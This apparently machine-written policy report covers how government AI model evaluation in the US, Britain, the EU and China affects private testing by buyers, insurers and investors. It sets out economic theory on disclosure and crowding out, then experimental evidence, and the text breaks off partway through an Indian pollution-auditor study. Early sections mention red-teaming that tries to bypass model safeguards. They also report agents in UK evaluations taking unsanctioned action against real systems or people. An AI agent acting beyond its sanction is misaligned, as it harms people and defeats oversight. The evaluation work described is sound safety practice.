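# Effects of government AI model evaluation on private testing and market assurance

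## What governments test, what they publish and who might rely on it

Government evaluation of an AI model is testing by a public body, before or after the model's release, to learn what the model can do and what harm it could help someone do. Britain set up an institute for this work in late 2023, and the United States followed within months. Most safety testing is still done by the companies that build the models or by independent evaluators to whom those companies give access. Private testing is testing that a developer, customer, insurer or independent evaluator does or pays for. How government evaluation affects private testing is much less clear than what government evaluation consists of.

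### How an evaluation works

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the government. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers sign agreements with CAISI and let it test models that the public cannot yet use. They also frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

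Testers want a version of the model without safeguards to measure its capability, and the finished version to see how well the safeguards hold. Developers train a commercial model to refuse a request for, say, a working attack on a power company's network. If the model refuses a tester's request, the tester learns that the training worked, but not whether the model is able to produce the attack. A thief who copied the model could use any such skill, and so could a user who found a prompt that gets round the refusals. Carvao (2026) writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI's methods include red-teaming, in which friendly testers play the attacker, and attempts to bypass a model's safety systems.

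Government evaluators mainly test models' abilities in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. In a typical cyber test, they give the model a set of tools and a target with a flaw in it, then score whether the model finds the flaw, whether it can exploit it, and how far it gets without human help. In biology and chemistry, they test the model without having it make anything. They pose practical problems that a weapon maker would face and compare the model's answers with those of specialists, or measure how much a novice gains from the model's help.

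Models that carry out long tasks by themselves, known as agents, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and that a tester who looks only at the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. The tests also carry risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

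The findings then go back to the developer. When the American institute signed its first agreements, it planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Carvao reports that CAISI's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Other parts of government also see results, because evaluators from several agencies take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. Investors, insurers and customers are not part of this arrangement and learn only what the government or the developer chooses to publish.

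### Evaluation, audit, certificate, licence

An evaluation of this kind produces findings, such as how many tasks the model solved or whether a particular prompt got past a filter. Evaluators can report these without first setting a pass mark.

An auditor starts from a claim or a rule and reports whether the company meets it, often examining the company's conduct as much as its product. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that AI companies made a voluntary safety pact with President Trump in September 2026, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These audits are private testing, although they came out of a White House agreement.

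Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It requires a public standard and a certifier willing to reject applicants. A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, so a government can stop a sale by refusing one. All of these except the licence are forms of assurance, meaning evidence from someone other than the user that a product or company is as claimed. A licence may also provide some assurance.

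A customer who hears that the government tested a model may act as if the government had approved it. In the United States, section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), bars reading the order's testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

### The American record

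On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines terms under which the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, work with the company on research into measuring capabilities and risks, and give it feedback. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier company.

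Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI early in Trump's second term. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. That is a respectable number of evaluations for so small an office, but outsiders can't tell from the total how any one model did.

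The announcement soon disappeared from the web. White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The officials were alarmed by the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks and which Anthropic had at first offered only to selected partners.

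Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process is meant to measure AI models' skill at cyber operations and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, makes that determination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that a single official therefore both sets the standard and applies it. Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development meets the designation, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

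The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, and the public release may come later still. The benchmarks concern only cyber capability, so biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also works on, do not affect which models the framework covers.

Within days of the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Until then, CAISI had been the main federal source of public information about what AI models can do and how they compare. It kept testing models but shared the results only within the government. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

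That summer the administration also showed that it could restrict a model without a licensing law. It forced Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a contest among cabinet members and presidential advisers. If that account is right, the test results would have been little help in predicting the next restriction.

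A White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was ready by the start of August but, according to Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Outsiders know about the framework's contents from leaks. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The administration has no plan to publish the framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Asked about the unclassified parts, a White House spokesperson told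 TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* that the lack of a classification did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

More than two dozen organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking for the framework's text, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. According to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, the participating companies or the legal basis. The government answered on 30 October that it would release nothing, but its letter came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, summarises the index, which lists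 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI labs, sent between late June and mid-September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So at least one model has met the designation, and officials have been choosing who gets to use it first, but outsiders cannot tell which model or which customers.

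CAISI, meanwhile, lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after a few days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. By 8 November, when AP published *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, officials at the center were reporting informally to a White House office, and the center had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research. Its allocation is $10 million a year. It had also acquired another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older name.

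### Britain, the European Union and China

UK AISI does similar work with much more money. In July, Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times; in November, the AP put its funding at eight times CAISI's. Both funding ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer's is lower because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan in CAISI's budget for the year. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so its findings cannot by themselves keep a model off the market. It has influence through other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and through developers, whose release documents credit it with finding specific vulnerabilities. These documents let outsiders see flaws that a government tester found, which they cannot do when CAISI stays silent, but they don't provide an overall grade for the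 model.

The European Union puts the duty to evaluate on the company. Under its AI Act of 2024, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most such systems, the provider checks its own work against the Act's requirements. For the rest, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, does so. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. General-purpose models, the kind CAISI tests, fall under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate their models themselves, including through adversarial testing. The Act set these duties to begin in August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them to begin in August 2026. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, points to repeated delays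 in the Act's wider timetable and politically fragile enforcement. Even so, in a survey of twenty jurisdictions that excludes the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body they looked at lacks the power to act on what it finds.

China's system is mandatory and applies to services offered to the public. According to Carvao, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps the registries. Of the regimes described here, this is the closest to a licence. Because it serves information control and content restriction as well as security, a completed filing is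 evidence that a service satisfied the state's content rules, but weaker evidence about whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

### Three audiences

Investors, insurers and buyers all have a reason to want someone else's opinion of a model, but they want it for different purposes.

Investors in an AI company want to know what might interrupt its revenue. The government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off foreign customers, and a test result that changed the likelihood of another such order would affect the company's value. Investors also care about lawsuits and about whether a company's account of its own safety work is true. For these purposes, a government evaluation is useful mostly for predicting what the government will do next.

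Insurers need to know how often something will go wrong, how much it will cost, and whether it will go wrong for many policyholders at once. Simultaneous losses are a particular problem with AI, because thousands of businesses may run on the same model and share its flaws. Details of how easily testers got past a model's safeguards, and whether the developer then fixed the problem, would help an underwriter set a premium, while a statement that the model is safe would hardly help.

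Most buyers, from hospitals and banks to government departments, want to know whether a product will do their particular job without leaking data or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. CAISI's tests focus on national security and were not designed to answer that, and a score from a model stripped of its safeguards applies to a version the customer will never receive. Buyers also need to know that the model will still be available next month. Five Democratic senators warned in an August letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, that customers may hedge by adopting Chinese models if they come to see American ones as liable to sudden cut-offs through an opaque process. Lawyers have begun to advise buyers too. Ropes & Gray's alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) addresses enterprises that deploy AI tools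 as well as developers, and describes an arrangement that is formally voluntary but backed by considerable administrative machinery.

The same fact can be good news to one of these readers and bad news to another. If it became known that the NSA had designated a model as "covered", an investor might rightly take it as proof that the developer was at the frontier, and an insurer might rightly take it as official notice that the model was unusually good at breaking into computers.

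### The two questions

One question about government evaluation is whether investors, insurers and buyers treat it as a quality signal, which is an observable fact, such as a rating or a certificate, from which people infer quality they cannot check themselves. The other is whether it reduces private testing, which economists call crowding out, or prompts more of it, which would make the two complements. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn raised a practical version of this question with the AP, asking what government testing is for if the government encourages the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders.

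When test results are secret, outsiders can learn only that testing took place. That is a weak signal, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have agreements with CAISI. It may distinguish those five from a developer with no agreement, but not from one another. A model's release is also shaky evidence that it tested well. A government that found something terrible might step in, and the summer of 2026 showed that governments sometimes do step in. But taking part is voluntary, officials have no formal veto, and according to Transformer, test results counted for little in the 2026 intervention.

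Government testing could either increase or reduce private testing. Insurers cannot replace their own checks with a report they are not allowed to read, which should limit crowding out, but they might still check less because they vaguely believe the government has already looked. Developers do receive the findings. They could drop in-house tests that CAISI also runs, or spend more on testing after learning of a gap they had missed. Outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened, because they would need to know what CAISI tests for to notice that a company had dropped a duplicate test, and CAISI has not been publishing its assessments since June 2026.

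## When theory predicts that a public result replaces private checking

Economists have studied the value of outside checks since 1970, when George Akerlof published "The Market for 'Lemons'", a paper about used cars. The owner knows whether a car is good and the buyer does not, so all cars of the same make and age sell at one price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. When they withdraw, average quality falls, which lowers the price, and owners of the next best cars withdraw too.

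Suppose cars are worth anything from 0 to 100 to their owners, evenly spread, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. All of them should be sold, but buyers can't tell the good cars from the bad ones. At a price of 60, only owners who value their cars below 60 will sell. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to buyers, so nobody will pay 60. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold.

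*Beyond Provenance* (2026) applies this reasoning to a possible market in the personalised memories that AI assistants build up. If only sellers know how faithful their memories are, the best ones leave the market. A certificate of origin would not help much, because the same memory can serve one purpose well and another badly. The certifier would have to measure performance for a particular buyer, task and host model, which is expensive.

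### Why sellers might volunteer the truth, and why they often don't

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately, showed that the lemons problem could disappear if sellers could prove their quality at no cost. The seller with the highest quality discloses it to avoid being paid the average price. The average quality of the silent sellers then falls, which gives the next best seller the same reason to disclose, until only the worst seller is silent. Buyers who understand this process, which economists call unraveling, treat silence as proof of the lowest quality. If it worked for AI, developers would publish their safety tests without being asked, and buyers would learn nothing new from a government evaluation.

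*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the theory and evidence, lists eight assumptions behind the result. Quality must vary along one scale. Sellers must know their own quality fully, be able to prove it for free, and not act strategically toward one another. Buyers must be alike, value every improvement, know the range of quality on offer, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

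The cost of proof alone can keep sellers silent. If products are worth 0 to 100 and proof costs 10, sellers below 20 stay silent, because silent products sell for 10 on average and a seller of quality 19 who paid for proof would keep only 9. Buyers also fail to treat silence as a bad sign. Restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulators made them publish, and patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average even when it withholds information. Two rival sellers may both keep quiet because disclosure would increase price competition between them. Cigarette makers had a further reason for silence about long-term harm, since advertising a less harmful brand would have reminded smokers that all brands were harmful. An AI developer that advertised that it gave weapon makers less help than its rivals did would face the same problem.

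The assumption that sellers know their own quality matters most for testing, because developers learn what their models can do by testing them. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a duty to disclose can discourage such testing. For example, a drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them. A public requirement can therefore reduce private testing even if no public body does any testing. If the law requires disclosure of only one dimension of quality, firms may also invest in that one and cut back on the others.

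### One buyer's decision to test

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an AI model handle its customer accounts. Let p be the probability that the model is acceptable, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it is not, and c the cost of a test that would settle the question. If the company buys without testing, it earns pG − (1−p)L on average. If it tests first and buys only if the model passes, it earns pG − c on average. It should therefore test when (1−p)L, the expected loss from buying an unacceptable model, exceeds c.

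With a gain of 100 and a loss of 200, four situations work out as follows.

| Situation | p | c | Earns if it buys untested | Earns if it tests first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No official result | 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Official pass that deserves full trust | 0.95 | 20 | 85 | 75 |
| The same pass, with official methods that make testing cheaper | 0.95 | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Official pass that covered only one risk | 0.7 in fact | 20 | 10 | 50 |

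In the first situation, the company tests. If an official pass raises p to 0.95, the company reasonably stops testing, because it now earns 85 instead of 50. Crowding out of this kind saves money, but testing becomes worthwhile again if the evaluators also publish their prompts and scoring methods, reducing the cost of a test to 5.

In the last row, the company reads the pass as a general endorsement, believes p to be 0.95, skips its test and expects to earn 85. But the pass covered only one risk and p is still 0.7, so the company earns 10. It would have earned 50 had the government never tested the model. Buyers could easily make this mistake with CAISI's national security tests, which were not designed to find out whether a model leaks account details.

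How a public result affects private testing depends on the buyer's potential loss and its initial estimate, p. With a loss of 200 and a test costing 20, a company stops testing once p passes 0.9. A bank that stands to lose 1,000 still tests at 0.95, because its expected loss is 50. A company that puts p at 0.1 neither buys nor tests, since a test would cost more than it could bring in. If an official result raises its estimate to 0.5, a test becomes worth 30 and the company starts testing. An unfavorable official result can also lead a buyer to resume testing, for example by lowering its estimate from 0.95 to 0.7. The rule assumes a perfect test. A test that catches only half of all bad models is worth half as much, so buyers stop testing at a lower p.

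### When everyone reads the same result

The company above cares only about the model, but insurers and investors also care about what other insurers and investors do. An insurer that charges far more than its competitors loses customers, and an investor's return on a share depends partly on what other investors will pay for it.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) presents the standard model of this situation. Each person chooses an action and wants it to be close to both the truth and everyone else's action. Each has a private signal and a public signal that everybody sees. Let α be the precision of the public signal (the reciprocal of the variance of its error), β the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, the weight people put on matching others. In equilibrium the public signal gets a weight of α/(α + (1−r)β). If the two signals are equally precise,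 the public signal gets half the weight when people care only about the truth (r = 0) and 80 per cent when r is 3/4.

People in the model have good reason to rely on the public signal, because it is evidence about both the truth and what everyone else has been told. But its error affects everyone's decision, so it doesn't average out the way private errors do. Matching others is also zero-sum, so society gains only when people get closer to the truth. Morris and Shin found that a more precise public signal can therefore leave society worse off, which happens when α/β is less than (2r−1)(1−r). In a closing remark, they added that people will have less reason to buy private information if it costs money.

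Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that improving public information can do harm only when that information is less than one-eighth as precise as what each person already knows. The threshold is (2r−1)(1−r), which peaks at 1/8 when r is 3/4. Svensson thought such imprecise public information very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any private forecaster. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted this conclusion in their reply, but pointed out that the condition is stricter when the choice is between publishing and saying nothing. Publishing is then better only if the public signal is more than 2r−1 times as precise as the private one. That ratio is one-half when r is 3/4 and nine-tenths when r is 0.95.

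Svensson's defence applies only partly to AI. Despite its small budget, CAISI surely knows more than any hospital or underwriter about a model's skill at breaking into computers. But a month's trial on the ward could easily tell a hospital more than eight times as much about whether the model reads its records correctly as any national security tester's measurements could.

The reply by Morris and colleagues also contains an example that matters for the design of official tests. A public body can publish either its best estimate, which shares some of its error with everyone's private information, or a cruder estimate whose error is independent. With r at one half, and the shared error entering the official data at full strength, people's average squared error is 0.39 under the best estimate and 0.35 under the cruder one, although the cruder one has twice the noise. Svensson answered that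 publishing the best estimate does good when the amount of shared error is more sensible. For AI, the example suggests that government testers who reuse a developer's own benchmarks will tend to repeat its mistakes, and buyers may mistake agreement between the two reports for confirmation.

### How much private checking disappears

Morris and Shin took private information as given. Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, let people buy it at a fixed price per unit of precision. Each person then buys 1/√price − α/(1−r) units, or none if that is negative, where α is the precision of public information, including what everyone knew beforehand, and r is the weight people put on matching others. A unit of public precision therefore displaces one unit of private precision when people don't care about matching others (r = 0),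 two at r = 1/2, and four at r = 3/4.

With a price of 0.01 and r at one half, people who have 2 units of public precision buy 6 private units, for a total of 8. If public precision rises to 3, they buy 4, for a total of 7. At 5 they buy none, so better public information has left everyone less well informed. Yet Colombo and Femminis show that welfare does not fall as long as a unit of public precision costs no more than a private one, and rises if it costs less, because people save more on checking than they lose in accuracy.

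Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, extended the analysis to a much wider range of settings, including ones in which people prefer to differ from one another. Szkup (2012), in slides on an earlier version of that paper, reports that private precision falls as public precision rises, and falls faster the more people want to coordinate. Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, reached a similar result with a different assumption about the cost of information. In that model, private information falls by exactly as much as public information rises if people have no motive to coordinate, and by more if they do, which lowers the total.

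Two assumptions in these models limit how far they apply to AI testing. First, the public and private signals concern the same unknown quantity, whereas a government's cyber test and a bank's accuracy test concern different ones and can hardly replace each other. Second, everyone knows exactly how good the public signal is. The models therefore leave out mistakes like that of the company that took a narrow pass for a broad one, and these may cause the most damaging form of crowding out.

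### When a public result raises the value of private information

Economists have also found that public information can increase private research under some conditions. *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* (Aoyagi, 2024) studies a trader who pays for information about a share and a market maker who sets the price. The market maker tries to infer what the trader knows from her orders, so the price moves against her as she buys. A public report shrinks her advantage over the market maker, which makes her own research less valuable. But it also gives the market maker another source of information, so the price reacts less to her orders and she can trade more heavily on what she knows. As the public report goes from uninformative to increasingly informative, spending on private research first rises and then falls.

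In the same model, a research firm that sells reports gives away some information to raise demand for the rest, but the free part is never more than half as precise as the paid part. Aoyagi lists five empirical studies that are consistent with crowding out in financial markets and four that found the opposite. The mechanism depends on someone profiting by trading before a price moves. It could apply to a fund that buys shares in AI companies, but not to a hospital choosing software, which has no such price to trade on.

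In Goldstein and Yang's *Good disclosure, bad disclosure* (2019), the effect of a public report on what lenders learn from the market depends on the report's subject. Lenders are deciding how much money to put into a firm. They know a lot about its product, because the firm shows it to them, but little about its competition. Speculators know a little about both, and their trades affect the firm's share price, which lenders use to learn what speculators know. If a public body publishes a report on competition, lenders learn from it directly, but speculators rely on it in place of their own knowledge of competition, so lenders learn less from the share price. Where the market is good at pooling information, that loss can outweigh the gain. If the report is about the product, speculators rely on it for that and trade mainly on what they know about competition, so lenders learn more about competition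 from the price.

Goldstein and Yang apply this to bank stress tests, in which regulators estimate how banks would fare in a crisis. Creditors usually have some idea of the quality of a bank's loans, so publishing information about it is beneficial. They know less about how one bank's failure would spread to others, and the effect of publishing that is uncertain. For an AI developer, the equivalent of loan quality might be its own test scores, which a large lender can ask to see in confidence. The equivalent of spreading failure might be the odds of a government restriction, about which many people each know a little. By this reasoning, an official report on the scores is safer to publish than one on the odds of a restriction. The argument again depends on the developer having a share price that lenders consult.

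Beliefs also affect whether a public result replaces private checking. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) presents a model in which people who lean strongly one way buy more information when they are promised free information later. This could happen with an insurer that is almost certain it should refuse to cover an AI product. One test of its own would not change its mind, so it doesn't run one. If an official result is also coming, the two together might change its mind, so the test becomes worth paying for.

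### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Most of the models so far take the quality of the public signal as given or let a benevolent planner choose it. But certifiers, like the research firm in Aoyagi's model, have their own motives. In Alessandro Lizzeri's (1999) model, a monopoly certifier that sets both its fee and its rule for reporting what it finds reveals only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

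Suppose again that products are worth 0 to 100, evenly spread, and that the certifier approves every seller who pays. Buyers assume that a product without approval is worthless. Every seller will then pay up to 50, because approved products sell at their average value of 50. The certifier can therefore take all the sales revenue, although its approval gives buyers no information about quality. If it published exact scores, only the better sellers would pay. It would earn most by charging 25, which the top half would pay, for an average of 12.5 per seller. If some products have negative value, the certifier rejects them, which is why it sets a minimal standard. Dranove and Jin report that competition between certifiers can reveal more information, but can also let sellers shop around for a favorable verdict.

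A government evaluator charges no fee, so it lacks the motive to withhold information that Lizzeri describes. It may have a weaker motive where testing is voluntary, because developers could withdraw if it published things they objected to. The American record doesn't show this happening, since CAISI published assessments under voluntary agreements until officials told it to stop.

A certificate can also affect the signals sellers send to prove themselves. In *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), an insurer examines a service provider and discloses information that makes the provider's costly signal to its client redundant. Some AI developers presumably pay outside testers partly to impress customers. If an official result impressed customers for free, a developer would cut that part of its spending, even if it were as careful about safety as before.

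A coarse signal reports a result as a pass or fail, or in a few grades, and hides the differences within each grade. Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen showed in "Coarse Grades" (2018) that it can leave the public better informed than an exact score, because more sellers will apply for it. If products are again worth 0 to 100 and certification costs the seller 40, only sellers above 80 apply for exact scores, and buyers cannot tell the other four-fifths apart. With a single pass mark at 50, approved products sell for 75 and the rest for 25, so every seller above 50 gains by paying the 40. The average squared error in buyers' estimates of value falls by about half.

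A pass affects buyers differently depending on what they need. With the same gain, loss and test cost as before, a buyer who can use any product above 45 would have tested without the pass but has no reason to test with it. For a buyer who needs at least 80, the pass raises the chance that the product is good enough from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, so testing goes from barely worth the money to clearly worth it.

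### When rules reward the result

A public result can displace private checking even when it provides no new information. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, made this argument about credit ratings in "The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?" (1999). He thought ratings gave investors little information beyond what bond prices already showed, and argued that rating agencies prospered because American financial rules had used ratings since the 1930s to decide which bonds banks and other institutions could hold, and on what terms. Partnoy used the term "regulatory licence" for the value a rating has because rules require or reward holding it, apart from any information it carries.

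"Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation" (2013), by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, models a rating agency that decides how carefully to examine bonds when rules favour those with high ratings. In the model, these rules always increase the number of highly rated bonds. A modest advantage for those bonds can make ratings either more or less informative to investors, but a large enough advantage leads the agency to stop examining bonds carefully and give out high ratings.

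A simplified version shows when an agency would stop checking. The agency rates 100 bonds, 60 of them good. Each good bond that finds a buyer creates a value of 10, each bad one destroys 15, and examining them all costs 100. Suppose the agency can collect the whole value in fees. Honest ratings earn it 500 after the cost of examination, and giving every bond a top rating without examination earns nothing. Now suppose a rule makes each top rating worth an extra 20. Honest ratings then earn 1,700 and indiscriminate ones 2,000. Indiscriminate rating becomes more profitable once the extra exceeds 12.5. Investors in this example know that the rating doesn't show whether a bond is good, and they pay for what the rule lets them do with a top-rated bond. Researchers have since measured how ratings and bond prices responded when such rules changed.

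Under the buyer's rule, a reward for using officially tested models can also stop a company from testing, even if its opinion of the model doesn't change. Suppose a regulation offers such a reward, perhaps lighter liability, worth 140 whether or not the model turns out well. The loss from a bad model then drops from 200 to 60. At p = 0.7 the company's expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18, less than the 20 it would spend on a test, so it stops testing. No such reward is known to come with American testing, but in Europe a high-risk system cannot go on sale without the CE mark.

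### Predictions that data could test

Theory alone cannot show whether private testing of AI will rise or fall, because the answer depends on quantities that have to be measured. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Silence Golden?* (2018) describes an attempt to measure such quantities in accounting, where it was also unclear which assumption was right. The researchers studied how closely managers' investment followed share prices, using a 1997 rule that changed what American companies had to report about their business segments. A study of AI would have to separate the effects below from any competition between government and private clients for evaluators and access to models.

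Private testing should fall after a public result if these models are right about crowding out, and in a recognisable pattern:

- Buyers with little to lose stop testing after an official pass, and buyers with a lot to lose carry on.
- Testing falls for the risks that the official test covered. If it also falls for risks the test left out, buyers are reading too much into the pass.
- The fall is steeper among insurers and investors who watch one another closely than among buyers who don't.
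- Developers cut the outside testing they advertise to customers more than the testing they keep to themselves.
- Where a rule rewards an official result, checking drops when the rule takes effect, even if nobody's opinion of the product has changed.

Public and private testing should rise together under other conditions:

- Publishing test methods increases private testing, and publishing a bare pass does so only among demanding buyers.
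- An official result draws first-time tests from buyers who had previously ruled the product out, and a worrying one draws tests from buyers who had taken it on trust.
- Spending on research by people who trade AI companies' shares goes up when official reports are vague and comes down as they become precise.

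## Experiments on labels, public signals and paid auditors

A firm that earns a certificate may already have been better than its rivals before it applied, which makes the certificate's effect hard to measure. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by deciding who sees a signal or faces a check, though they usually give up some realism. The experiments on public signals and AI labels took place in laboratories and online surveys, and only the auditor experiment changed the rules of a real market.

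### Two hints about one number

In Morris and Shin's model, people who want to match one another rely on a public signal more than its accuracy justifies. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, measured the size of this effect. They recruited 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg, for 18 sessions of 16 people each. In every round the software paired the participants at random and drew a number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Each participant received a public hint, which the partner also saw, and a private one. The hints were equally accurate, and each could be up to 10 above or below the number.

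Participants then chose a number. They lost points for missing the true number, for missing their partner's choice, or for both, and the researchers varied how much each counted. Suppose the true number is 200, the public hint 206 and the private hint 196. A participant scored only on the true number should choose the midpoint of the hints, 201. If matching the partner counts for half the payoff, the public hint should in theory get two-thirds of the weight, so the choice should be about 202.7.

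| Share of the payoff that came from matching | Predicted weight on the public hint | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48–49% |
| A quarter | 57% | 51–52% |
| Half | 67% | 52–59% |
| All | 100% | 67–82% |

The observed figures are averages for different groups of sessions and, in games long enough to split, for the first and second halves of play. Participants leaned toward the public hint, but much less than the model predicts. When matching counted for half, the model predicts a weight on the public hint 17 percentage points above an even split, but participants' weights were only 2 to 9 points above it. Twenty or thirty rounds of practice did not bring them closer to the prediction. When matching counted for a quarter, their choices were hard to distinguish from those of people who had no reason to match.

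Cornand and Heinemann attribute the gap mainly to how far people think ahead. A participant who thinks only about the true number weights the two hints equally. If a participant expects their partner to do this, and matching the partner counts for half the payoff, the best reply is to put 62.5 per cent of the weight on the public hint. The full prediction requires each player to repeat this step without end, but average behaviour was closer to taking it once. Participants also underestimated how much they could learn from the public hint about their partner's beliefs.

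This weakens Morris and Shin's warning that a more precise public signal can do harm. Cornand and Heinemann show that in the same model, such a signal always leaves society better off if people reason only one step past the even split. If insurers and investors reason as the Strasbourg students did, an imprecise government test is less likely to pull the whole market away from what its members privately know. They may reason differently, though, because the students met a new partner in almost every round, while insurers watch the same competitors' prices for years and can learn how closely everyone follows an official result.

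The games also show why people who need to agree value a public signal. In one version only matching counted, and a perfect match earned 100 points. Groups given only a public hint averaged 92 points a round, compared with 10 for groups given only private hints. When the groups with private hints later received a public hint as well, they averaged 88.

Participants got both hints free, so these games can't show whether people stop looking for private information when a public source exists. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* comes closer because it also studies how much attention people give each source. In its laboratory experiment, a stronger motive to coordinate led people to give public disclosures more attention and weight, though again by less than theory predicts. Crowding out also requires people to give private sources less attention, which follows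 only if attention or money is limited.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order requires plants with high pollution potential to send the state's pollution control board an audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

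*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, run with the board. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one.

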